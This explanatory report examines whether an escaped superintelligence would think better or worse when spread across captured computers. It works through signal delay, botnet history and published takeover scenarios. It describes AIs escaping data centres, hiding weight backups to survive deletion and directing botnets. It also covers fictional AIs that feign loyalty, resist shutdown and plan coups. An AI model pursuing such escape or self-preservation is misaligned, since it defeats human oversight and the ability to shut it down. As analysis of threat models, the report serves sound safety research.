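# Would a superintelligence that spread across networked computers grow stronger or weaker?

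## The claim that spreading weakens a mind

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Many accounts of how one could become dangerous include a step where it escapes its data centre, breaks into computers across the internet, and gains power with each one it takes over. Critics doubt this step. They argue that a mind spread over slow connections would think more slowly and less coherently than it did in one data centre, making it less capable despite the extra hardware. This claim has no settled name, so this report calls it "the dilution argument".

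Suppose a capable AI gains control of a million ordinary computers, mostly laptops and office desktops. Together they have far more memory than the system had before, and they can do far more arithmetic per second. Whether this makes the AI smarter depends on what connects the machines and what it runs on them, because it can be hard to make even a thousand computers cooperate on one calculation.

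### How a neural network sits on its hardware

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A trained network is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the network does its job. According to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the largest model with publicly known training details is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion weights and uses 288 billion of them at any one step.

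Inference is running a trained network to get output from it. The computer turns the input into numbers and processes them layer by layer. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights to produce new numbers, called activations, which go to the next layer. The weights stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input, and a layer can't start until it has the previous layer's activations. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token ordinarily takes another pass through all the layers.

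Two trillion weights at one byte each fill 2 terabytes. An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of working memory, so it would take 125 laptops just to hold them. Engineers therefore run large models on many chips at once, and the chips have to exchange data. A node is one machine, or one group of chips with very fast connections among them. The links between nodes are limited by latency and bandwidth. Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one machine to another. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message needs at least 30 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, exchanges data with neighbouring chips at hundreds of gigabytes per second. A home connection of 100 megabits per second carries 12.5 megabytes per second, tens of thousands of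 times less. Money can buy more bandwidth, but it can't reduce latency much unless the machines are moved closer together.

### Three things that "spreading" can mean

The AI could use the million computers in quite different ways, and people who talk about it "spreading across the internet" often don't specify which they mean.

It could split itself. Splitting means running one mind's computation in parts on several machines, none of which can run it alone. Engineers do this inside data centres all the time: they give each node some of the layers, or they divide the big multiplications within a layer among several nodes, a method that Epoch AI lists under the name tensor parallelism. Either way activations have to cross the links again and again. Take the 125 laptops, give each a run of consecutive layers, and let every hop between them take 30 milliseconds. The activations then spend nearly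 four seconds in transit for each token, before anyone counts the time for arithmetic, and a sentence of twenty tokens takes more than a minute. (This is a crude example. A sensible attacker would pick laptops in the same city and cut the delay a great deal.)

A superintelligence could copy itself by running a complete instance of the same mind on each of several machines or clusters. The weights would then cross the network only once, and the activations would stay within each machine or cluster. Sending 2 terabytes over that 100-megabit home connection takes about 44 hours, but afterward the new copy thinks as fast as its own hardware allows. Copies can exchange messages when they need to, much as people do. No copy is smarter than the original, but together they can do more work.

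The mind could also move, leaving one large cluster and starting up intact on another. Again the network carries the weights once. If the new cluster is as good as the old one, the mind thinks exactly as well as before. Moving this way doesn't spread the mind out in any sense that would slow it down, though stories of AI escape tend to confuse it with splitting, since in both cases the system has "got out onto the internet".

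A million laptops could also be split into 8,000 groups of 125, with each group holding one complete but very slow copy of the 2-trillion-weight model. Those 8,000 slow minds might well be more useful than one fast one for reading a large number of stolen documents, but probably not for out-thinking a human defender during a live break-in.

The dilution argument applies directly only to splitting, where parts of a single computation sit idle while they wait for one another. Complete copies don't wait like that, and neither does a mind that has moved. So to show that spreading in general makes an AI weaker, a critic must also show either that splitting is the only option or that copying fails for some other reason.

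### The argument in four premises

Nobody has set the dilution argument out from start to finish. Assembled from the places where critics have made parts of it, it runs like this:

1. A highly capable mind needs more hardware than any one obtainable machine has, so spreading it means splitting it.
2. Its parts must exchange information often, so slow links slow its thought.
3. The costs of coordination outgrow the gain from added machines.
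4. If the mind runs as separate copies instead, the copies diverge and stop acting as one.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on which machines are "obtainable". If "machine" means a laptop, the premise is true of today's largest models, and they are still growing. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which were becoming smaller and more distributed, with present-day AIs, which are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical future model with 72 trillion weights, which at one byte each would need the memory of 4,500 laptops. But a tightly connected cluster counts as one node, and the same trend that puts models out of reach of laptops also produces more clusters big enough to run them whole. An AI that can break into one of those clusters, or rent time on it with stolen money, doesn't need to split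 across the public internet.

Premise 2 is clearly true of current neural networks split into small pieces, because activations must pass through every piece for each token. It is less clearly true of minds in general. A company with offices on three continents can operate with only a few messages an hour between them, and an AI designed for slow links might organise its thinking similarly. How much capability it would lose by doing so is an empirical question.

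Premise 3 is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that returns diminish, meaning that the thousandth machine helps less than the tenth. With diminishing returns, an AI could still get steadily more powerful as it captured hardware, though at a disappointing rate. The premise as written holds only if returns turn negative, at least past some point, so that the thousandth machine makes the whole system slower than it was with 999.

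Premise 4 concerns goals and trust and has little to do with latency. Two copies that start out identical will have different experiences, and someone may retrain one of them. A critic needs this premise because copying gets around the other three. Premise 4 is also the hardest to support with physics or computer science.

Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish that spreading makes the AI *weaker*. An AI that still has its original cluster can keep thinking there, whatever other machines it captures. It can leave those machines idle or use them for other things, such as hiding its traffic or storing backups of its weights. The conclusion follows only for an AI that has lost its original cluster and has to run on captured machines. For an AI that keeps its cluster, the premises show at most that the extra machines add little to its intelligence, and most critics claim no more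 than that when they are careful.

### Where the argument comes from

The pieces of this argument come from writers who mostly weren't answering one another. Anders Sandberg worked out how signal delay limits very large minds. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, listed distance as one of the constraints on a single AI's rise to dominance. Engineers who work with supercomputers and AI chips have made the case in forum comments, in terms of the network hardware they know. An early version that combines several of the premises appears in replies to Katja Grace's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014) on the online forum LessWrong.

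Grace posted the request for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, no later than 19 June 2014, when a LessWrong post linked to the thread. She asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain control of substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years. One commenter described an AI that tries a published security flaw on as many targets as it can, searches each captured computer for passwords and software signing keys, and eventually reaches a developer's workstation at a large software company. It then sends out an update that gives it control of every computer the software runs on. It uses these computers to suppress news of its existence, to operate factory robots and, in the commenter's words, "to think". Another participant agreed that rapidly taking over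 many computers would greatly increase the AI's power.

The objections concerned how well a spread-out superintelligence could think. The first arose in a dispute over how much of the world's computing Google controlled. One participant said that for the vast majority of problems they would rather have Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, than every computer Google owned. They argued that a million servers scattered over the globe suit only very easy jobs like SETI@home, the volunteer project in which home computers searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien life. Each computer could analyze its own stretch of recording independently, but most algorithms are harder to divide this way. A separate comment made the same complaint about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and its writer promised to follow up with something more constructive.

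The longest comment on the subject seems to be the result. It repeats a sentence from the botnet comment almost word for word, so the same person presumably wrote both. The writer calls it an incomplete framework, then asks what hardware an AI would need if it wanted to turn the solar system into paperclips (a stock example of a pointless goal). Most estimates, the writer says, put the human brain at around 10 petaflops, or 10^16 arithmetic operations per second. By that measure, even an AI a thousand times more efficient than a brain would need 10 teraflops, or 10^13 operations per second, and therefore couldn't "copy itself into every microwave on the planet". The writer guesses that it would also need at least tens of terabytes of memory, because accurately modeling a few dozen water molecules takes gigabytes, and an AI that converses with half the world has to keep track of all those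 conversations.

The writer next compares these needs with the computers of 2014 and the decade after. In 2014 a handful of computers could manage about 10 petaflops, and ten years later there would presumably be a handful 100 to 1,000 times larger. By then a phone might reach 10 gigaflops (10^10 operations per second) and a typical desktop a teraflop. The writer thinks these guesses are unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and concludes that the AI could probably run only on a supercomputer, which is premise 1. The writer has little confidence in this conclusion because nobody has a good estimate of how efficiently the brain computes.

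Premises 2 and 3 follow in the same comment. The writer argues that problem-solving ability generally doesn't grow in proportion to computing power, because managing more machines and combining their results takes work. Extra processors can slow down a solution, and a great many of them tend to produce something like Twitch Plays Pokémon, the 2014 experiment in which thousands of people steered one video-game character by typing commands at once. It therefore "isn't clear how useful" it would be for an AI to take over more computers through internet connections that are orders of magnitude slower than its internal ones. The rest of the comment is about the limits of intelligence more broadly. The writer doubts, for instance, that an AI would be much better than people at reading faces, but expects it to excel at long chains of sequential reasoning. Though the writer doesn't draw the connection,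 that last point fits the case against splitting, because more machines don't help when each step needs the result of the one before.

Premise 4 is missing from the comment, but something similar appears elsewhere in the thread. One participant suggested that a confined AI might broadcast its source code so that people all over the world would rebuild it. Another replied that an AI should expect this to go badly, because the people rebuilding it would change its goals to things like "make bob rich". In this scenario, the copies diverge because humans tamper with them. No one discussed whether the copies would also diverge if left alone.

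Not everyone in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* accepted that a capable AI must be large, either. One contributor imagined that brains turn out to be extremely inefficient, and that once someone understands the principles, a ten-year-old laptop is enough to surpass the best robotics of the day. Premise 1 would then be false, and the AI could copy itself almost anywhere.

### Which of the figures have aged

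Twelve years later, the long comment's hardware forecasts have proved accurate for supercomputers but much too low for small machines. Its estimate for the brain, about 10^16 calculations per second, is still in use, and Takahashi gives about the same figure. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 operations per second in 2022, a hundred times the 10 petaflops the comment started from, as forecast. By the middle of the 2020s, the graphics processor in an expensive phone could do more than a teraflop, over a hundred times the predicted figure and well outside the comment's margin of error. A desktop with a good graphics card does tens of teraflops, which is more than the comment's estimate of what an AI a thousand times as efficient as a brain would need.

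The biggest change is that many more places now have 10 petaflops of computing power. One H100 chip does nearly a petaflop of the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, so about ten of them match the brain estimate, at least on paper. Supercomputer rankings use higher-precision arithmetic, so comparing the two somewhat overstates the H100's relative speed. Companies have installed hundreds of thousands of such chips.

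The 2014 commenter's memory figure, "tens of terabytes", has held up better. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov estimated that the largest flagship models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, probably had several trillion weights and needed several terabytes of fast memory within a single tightly linked system. Google's systems had 8 terabytes, Amazon's 6, Nvidia's newer ones 14 to 20, and Nvidia's older ones 0.6 to 1.4. The commenter came close partly by luck, having reasoned from water molecules and simultaneous conversations. Nesov's estimate was also for serving a model efficiently to many customers, and one slow copy for the AI's own use could run with less memory.

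Arithmetic no longer keeps large models off ordinary computers, but memory limits and slow connections still do. Internet connections remain far slower than those inside a machine. The comment concluded that the AI would need a supercomputer, but that requirement is much less confining now than in 2014, when only a handful of machines were suitable.

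## What fast-takeoff scenarios expect from copying and captured machines

The objections in the 2014 LessWrong thread were mainly to the idea that an AI could think better on captured computers. They only slightly weaken the better-known takeover scenarios, which on the whole depend very little on captured computers for that purpose.

Most of these scenarios include a fast takeoff, which is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. Spreading is a separate event, because an AI could go through a fast takeoff without leaving its building, and a very simple program can spread to a hundred thousand computers within a day.

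### Where the AI runs in four scenarios

In the takeover story in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), programmers build an AI that becomes better than they are at designing AI. It improves itself until it is far beyond any human, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when it is ready to win. By then it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one agent dominate all others. The AI escapes onto the internet during its secret preparation. Bostrom writes that spreading there may give it more hardware and knowledge, and so widen its intellectual lead. The dilution argument contradicts this claim, but Bostrom spends only about a sentence on it. The AI is already superintelligent when it escapes, so the story still works if the claim is wrong.

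Hardware matters more to Bostrom's explanation of why a takeoff might be fast. He describes a "hardware overhang", in which by the time someone writes human-level software, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies or to run it at great speed. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that researchers with a promising AI would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could get. It adds that many algorithms don't run much faster on more processors until someone works out how to divide them up, and that a young AI's limited initial hardware would restrict how much it could help with this.

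Companies have since behaved much as the essay predicted, training their best models on enormous clusters. But training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just finished training has the hardware to run many copies. Holden Karnofsky builds his scenario on this gap in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power that created the AI could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over a thousand times the staff of Intel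 or Google.

How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million at a time. If it took 100 days, they could run over a billion. (This counts arithmetic only and ignores memory, which may well be the tighter limit.)

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies are about as clever as skilled people, and they are dangerous because there are so many of them. They don't have to capture the machines they start on, since their makers run them there for profit. They do need somewhere safe from being switched off, which he calls an "AI headquarters". He also considers a world where people limit human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computing power, and thinks it may be even more dangerous. A single AI that broke into enough servers to make a few copies could then earn money and rent more servers with little competition.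 He simply assumes that the copies coordinate, and suggests in a footnote that they could email each other, which wouldn't require fast links.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the AI in data centres for longer, and the company running it knows about every copy. The scenario follows that company, a fictional American one called OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3, each thinking about 30 times as fast as a human. By September it has 300,000 copies of the stronger Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and later 400,000 of Agent-5, which share a memory bank.

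The Agent-3 copies use 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. If the company gave them all of it, and one copy running at 30 times human speed counts as 30 workers, the company would have the equivalent of 100 million workers. This crude estimate is within a factor of several of Karnofsky's.

Agent-4 doesn't share its makers' goals and is a superhuman hacker, yet it doesn't try to escape. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues explain in a note that they think escape is possible but not the most likely course, because somebody would eventually notice. An AI that stays where it is and seems loyal gets more and more responsibility, including the design of its successor. They also give some reasons why they might be wrong, though these don't include the AI thinking better on more hardware. Agent-4 might find it hard to give its successor the right goals, getting caught might do it little harm, and copies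 outside could act quickly without human approval.

AI 2027 mentions distance once, in a note on OpenBrain's computing network. The company's campuses are "sprawled across the country" and connected by billions of dollars' worth of fibre. According to the note, they work almost as if they were next door, with a delay of only a few milliseconds. That figure is right for campuses up to about a thousand kilometres apart, but a signal from coast to coast takes at least 20 milliseconds. The network also relies on private cables built for the purpose, which no botnet has.

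The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed repeatedly since it was published. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest change came in November, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had expected it to five months later. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. These forecasts bear on spreading because an AI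 has less to gain by leaving a data centre if it can improve faster through research inside one.

The dilution argument conflicts most directly with the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most AI) for 16 hours. Sable has a "parallel scaling law", meaning it performs better on more machines. Passages collected in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compare Sable to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" rather than 200,000 people talking.

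This is the opposite of the critics' claim that the overhead of coordination outgrows the gains. But the chips in question are at an AI company's disposal, where links are fast. After Sable escapes, it acquires 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of what it had overnight, according to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One central instance runs there continuously and coordinates the others around the world. If the scaling law holds, this instance thinks less well than the Sable that spent the night on mathematics. It gains influence anyway, largely because Galvanic releases a smaller model that Sable has secretly designed, and the public starts using it. Sable becomes superintelligent only after three years, when it understands its own workings well enough to rewrite them. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI becomes superintelligent before it escapes.

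Yudkowsky and Soares don't present this as the most likely course. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that Sable could plausibly have gone straight to superintelligence. The scaling law isn't essential to the danger either. AI in Context, a video channel, dropped it when retelling the story and depicted Sable as many separate copies, because today's AIs work more like that. Another page on the book's website, *Can we just pull the plug?*, suggests that an escaped AI might move to a rogue state's data centre, or run "much smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers". An AI that moved to the data centre would stay intact, and the smaller copies would fit on their machines without being split, though they would presumably be less capable.

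### Four uses for a captured computer

An AI could want other people's computers for survival, for access to whatever they control, for more workers, or for more thinking. These purposes place very different demands on the network.

Survival requires the least, because an AI can outlast an attempt to delete it if its weights are stored in more places than anyone will search. The 2-trillion-weight model that needs 125 laptops to run fits on a single 2-terabyte disk when it is idle. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding any given stored copy, and finding one doesn't help them find another, they have about a 0.5% chance of finding all of 50 copies. The second assumption favors the AI, since in practice whatever turned up the first copy would probably turn up many more. A stored copy also can't do anything until someone loads it onto a machine that can run it, so extra copies only help an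 AI come back later.

Access to a captured machine can be more valuable than any amount of computing power, for example when the machine is a laptop its owner uses to approve bank transfers or adjust a power grid. The AI doesn't have to run on the laptop. It can leave a simple program there that carries out instructions and reports back, while the AI itself keeps running, undivided, in one place. Sending a different 1-kilobyte instruction to each of a million machines takes a gigabyte of traffic, or eight seconds on an ordinary 1-gigabit connection. A delay of 30 milliseconds makes no difference to a program that will spend the next hour on its task.

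Central control is limited by how much the AI in charge can attend to. If each of those million programs sent back one 500-token page every hour, the central AI would have to read about 140,000 tokens per second. It would need the remote programs to filter their reports, or copies of itself to act as middle managers. Existing machines also limit what it can do. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that an AI aiming at domination would need power supplies, raw materials and factories on a scale that takes years or decades to build, however clever it is. Captured computers let it use only the existing factories that a computer can operate.

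In *AI 2027* and Karnofsky's essay, the copies serve as extra workers, each a complete mind with its own job. Once the model's weights have reached each machine, the network only has to carry assignments and results. How much the extra workers achieve depends on how well the work can be divided, which would be a problem even if they all ran in the same room.

An AI needs to run its mind across the captured machines only if it wants to use them to make that one mind think faster or more deeply. Even then, it can get some of the benefit by giving the machines separate calculations. To test a million candidate drug molecules, for example, it could send each machine a batch and wait for the scores, much as SETI@home did with radio recordings, though it would still reason about the results in one place. None of the four scenarios depends on an AI running its own thoughts on a botnet. Bostrom's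 one sentence about gaining hardware from the internet comes closest.

### What worms and botnets show

Programs with no intelligence have been spreading across networks since the 1980s. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and some worms build botnets as they spread. Recorded botnet sizes are often rough, because investigators usually count network addresses and one computer can appear under several.

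| Program | Active from | Recorded size | Speed or persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1988 | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | Spread mostly within a day |
| Code Red | 2001 | 359,000 computers | Reached that size in under 14 hours |
| Slammer | 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | Hit 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes |
| Conficker | 2008 | Estimates of 9 to 15 million computers in early 2009 | Still on about 400,000 in 2015 |
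| Emotet | 2014 | 1.6 million computers in the ten months before a police operation in January 2021 | Active again by November 2021 |
| Mirai | 2016 | 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices at its peak | Reached 65,000 in its first 20 hours |

In October 2016, a few people used the Mirai botnet to make Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day, though its devices couldn't have run even a small language model. Botnets generally work this way, with people making the decisions and the captured machines running very simple programs. Criminals make money from them chiefly by exploiting or selling access to the machines. An AI directing a botnet could read faster than a person and work without sleep.

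However, these figures are not a good estimate of how much hardware an AI could hold. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while Sable's weights take up 8 terabytes, about 20 billion times as much. Copying them over the 100-megabit home connection from the earlier example would take about a week. Many worms also last because they use so little of a computer that its owner never notices. A large model at work would keep expensive chips busy around the clock, and people paying for the electricity tend to investigate such heavy use.

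Infecting a machine also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. Conficker reached millions of computers, but a coalition of companies and researchers blocked most of the channels through which its makers could send it orders. The makers got a few updates through, but did surprisingly little with what may have been the largest botnet of its day. The coalition was much worse at cleaning the infected machines, so Conficker survived for years but was of little use to anyone. Emotet's operators lost their network when police in several countries seized its servers, and they took most of a year to return.

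Captured machines also come and go as their owners switch them off or repair them. This hardly affects a botnet that sends spam, but it would badly disrupt a model split across many machines. If one copy of a model is spread over 125 laptops, and each has a 1% chance of dropping out in any given hour, there is only a 28% chance that all of them stay available for the hour. Spare laptops would help, but they would require capturing more machines and sending more traffic between them.

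These programs faced fairly weak opposition. Defenders were trying to limit a nuisance or a crime, and nobody thought it worth disconnecting a country or shutting down whole data centres. Governments might do both if an AI seemed to threaten everyone. But Slammer couldn't adapt when network operators began to block it, and a capable AI could. We can't tell from past worms which difference would matter more, because no worm has been that capable or frightened defenders that much.

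### The case for takeoff in four premises

The argument that a spreading AI would grow stronger also has four premises:

1. A dangerous mind fits on hardware that an AI can obtain, or soon will, or else the AI can take over whole clusters.
2. Copies can divide work among themselves with little loss.
3. The copies' aims stay close enough for them to act together.
4. The AI can gain enough machines before anyone stops it.

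The first scenario offers two routes, and only one has to work for the argument to hold. Sable takes over a cluster of 2,000 GPUs, so the critics' point about laptops' small memory doesn't apply.

"Little loss" in the second premise can't mean that a thousand copies do a thousand times as much work, and *AI 2027* doesn't assume that they do. Its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. That equals the labour of 1.5 million top coders, but it makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks and to diminishing returns on coding. By September the company has 300,000 better copies, and its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast, limited by a shortage of computing power for experiments. So the scenario reaches superintelligence within months even though nearly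 all the extra labour is wasted. It is enough for a takeoff that more copies keep helping somewhat, which is a much weaker claim than the premise seems to make.

All four scenarios need some version of the third premise, and they support it in different ways. Karnofsky assumes it so that he can ask what would happen next. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues argue that training has made individual copies of Agent-4 indifferent to being shut down, so the collective has far fewer factions than a human organisation. They therefore write about "Agent-4" as if it were one person. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable itself worries about the problem and holds off improving itself through further training because that would change its goals.

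The dilution argument has no counterpart to the fourth premise, because it covers how well a spread-out mind works and leaves out anyone trying to stop it. Karnofsky's scenario of a single AI in a cautious world depends heavily on this premise, while the Agent-4 scenario barely needs it, since OpenBrain keeps buying Agent-4 more machines.

Some recent evidence about break-ins comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), which describes four cases in which Anthropic's models got into real outside systems during tests. Each case involved a single instance that did not try to coordinate with other agents. Holding on to enough hardware to run a large model while the hardware's owners try to take it back is much harder than breaking in.

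Defenders can also slow an AI down before it has captured any machines. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy the 2.5 terabytes of Agent-2 out of OpenBrain's data centres in under two hours. The company then closes many of its fast outside connections, so that a thief would need more than three months to copy out Agent-3's 10 terabytes. That is at most about 1.3 megabytes per second, roughly a tenth of the speed of the home connection. The precaution is little burden to OpenBrain, and it would hinder an AI trying to copy itself out just as much as a foreign spy. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 has 400,000 superhuman copies at work and could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it holds back because the humans "could still likely 'pull the plug'".

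## Signal delay and the size of a mind

An AI spread across the world's computers would have to wait for signals to travel between them. No signal can go faster than light, so this limit applies to every possible mind. The more thinking the mind could do during the wait, the more the wait matters.

### The delay ratio

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, put that comparison into a single number. He was writing about "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet or larger, but the formula works for anything that computes:

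S = L / (v × t)

L is the length of the system, v is the speed of signals inside it, and t is the time of one processing step, such as a clock cycle in a chip. A signal takes L / v to cross the system. Dividing that time by t gives the delay ratio, S, which is the number of steps that pass during one crossing. If S is well below 1, a signal from any part can reach every other part before the next step. If S is 1,000, a part that needs data from the far end must wait 1,000 steps or process something else in the meantime.

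For a human brain, Sandberg assumed a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, which gives an S of about 1. For a microprocessor he gave an S of 0.01 to 0.001, so one part of a chip hardly ever had to wait for another. He added that the problem was growing, and a later blog post of his, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, put the figure for a chip at about 0.3.

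Sandberg puts S for the Internet at about 3, "slightly higher than the human mind", which would make the Internet almost as well suited to a single mind as a brain is. He doesn't say what step time he used, but his other figures imply about a millisecond, which is his figure for a neuron. He gives the Internet's size as 10^6 metres and its signals as close to the speed of light, so a crossing takes about 3.3 milliseconds, and S is 3 only if each step lasts about a millisecond. His length of 1,000 kilometres is also rather short. The sentence that gives it also mentions intercontinental delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which would make S a few hundred with millisecond steps.

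Computers take much shorter steps than neurons do. A modern chip's clock cycle lasts a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) or less, and light in fibre needs about 100 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth. Dividing 100 milliseconds by one nanosecond gives an S of 100 million.

| Distance by fibre | Delay | S with 1-millisecond steps | S with 1-microsecond steps | S with 1-nanosecond steps |
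|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres (a large data hall) | 0.5 microseconds | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 50 kilometres (a city) | 0.25 milliseconds | 0.25 | 250 | 250,000 |
| 6,000 kilometres (an ocean) | 30 milliseconds | 30 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 20,000 kilometres (halfway round the Earth) | 100 milliseconds | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million |

An S of 100 million doesn't by itself rule out a mind spread over the planet. A single data hall has an S of 500 by the same measure, and the leading AI systems run in data halls without much trouble because their programs don't need a message from across the room on every clock tick. For example, a neural network split by layers sends activations onward only when a whole layer is finished. To judge whether a mind can spread, then, t should be the time its parts can work before they need data from one another. That time depends on the software as well as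 the chip, and a designer can change it.

### How large a mind can be at a given speed

In a later post, Sandberg uses the ratio to derive a limit on size. If a system has to stay synchronized, a signal must be able to cross all of it within one step of duration t. A sphere of radius R is 2R across, and light moves at speed c, so 2R / c must be less than t. The radius must therefore be less than tc / 2, or tc / 4 if a part has to send a request and wait for the answer.

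Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a synchronized system with nanosecond steps can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres, or 7.5 if its parts need replies within each step. Sandberg thinks the fastest that molecules could switch without breaking apart is about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. With steps that short, the maximum radius is around a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 kilometres needs at least 0.04 seconds for each synchronized step, which limits it to 25 steps a second.

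A delay of 100 milliseconds is long for a computer but not for a human mind, which acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds even though single neurons work in milliseconds. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds, so Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running as software at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. The Earth is less than 13,000 kilometres across. Real cables follow the surface and carry light at only two-thirds of its full speed, but a signal can just reach the far side of the world in 100 milliseconds. By this estimate, a mind that thinks no faster than a person could span the planet.

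A faster mind has to be smaller because its signals don't speed up with its thinking. If it runs k times as fast as a human, its size is limited to 30,000 / k kilometres. At 50 times human speed, the speed *AI 2027* gives Agent-4, the limit is 600 kilometres, or about 400 kilometres if the signals travel through fibre. At 1,000 times human speed it is 30 kilometres, and at a million times it is 30 metres, which is smaller than many data halls.

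Keith Henson, an engineer and early space-settlement activist, worked through the million-fold case for uploaded people, meaning human minds that run as software. Henson (2012), in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, had "long had misgivings" about very large minds, since a mind can't be "of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. He allowed a delay of two subjective seconds for a question and its answer, about the most that a telephone-like conversation can bear. At normal speed this lets the speakers be 300,000 kilometres apart, and at a million times normal speed, 300 metres. If each mind fills a 10-centimetre cube and they cover a sphere 300 metres across in a single layer, there is room for 28 million of them. Every further tenfold speed-up divides the diameter by ten and the population by a hundred. (Some of Henson's other numbers need care. He says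 a round trip to the far side of the Earth would last a subjective three days, but his own figure for light circling the planet gives about a day and a half.)

Henson got the factor of a million by comparing a brain, whose equivalent clock rate he puts at about 200 hertz, with hardware running at 200 million hertz. A mind would run that much faster only if the hardware did as much work per cycle as a brain does. Today's chips don't come close, because they have to work through a large network piece by piece. The speedup determines how long a signal delay seems to the mind. A message by fibre to the far side of the world and back takes 0.2 seconds, which is equivalent to 10 seconds for a mind at 50 times human speed and more than two days for one at a million times human speed.

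A limit on the size of one community also doesn't mean the total must stay small. Tim Freeman, a reader who commented on Henson's article, accepted the limit but pointed out that any community able to produce more than one offshoot like itself would still fill the universe with computers, though they would belong to "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". In a mailing-list discussion where Henson later reposted the article, Resch (2024), in *Upload/Download*, expected the future to be miniaturized and local, with many copies of large groups of minds kept in compact clusters. Both took the speed of light seriously, and they predicted copying rather than weak minds.

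### A dispute over 22 milliseconds

The same disagreement had come up earlier on LessWrong, under the post *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, which appeared no later than December 2011. The post is mostly about raising human-like AIs in a simulated world where they would believe they were human. It also assumes that bandwidth and latency will make smaller AIs much faster and more efficient, so a community of separate AIs is more likely than a single giant one. In the comments someone, presumably the post's author, went further and said that physics rules out Jupiter brains. This person would probably choose a computer 10^10 times smaller over a planet-sized one.

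If "smaller" refers to volume, the radius shrinks by the cube root of 10^10, or about 2,150. An Earth-sized computer becomes a ball about three kilometres in radius. Signals cross it in about 1/2,150 of the time, but it has only a ten-billionth of the room for memory and processors. Shrinking would help a mind that spends nearly all its time waiting for its own signals, but would badly harm one that is short of memory.

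Another participant made roughly that objection, saying that the data centre needed to put seven billion people into virtual reality would be huge and that the demand for storage seemed substantial. Light takes 22 milliseconds to get from one side of the Earth to the other, which makes delay "a relatively minor issue for large brains".

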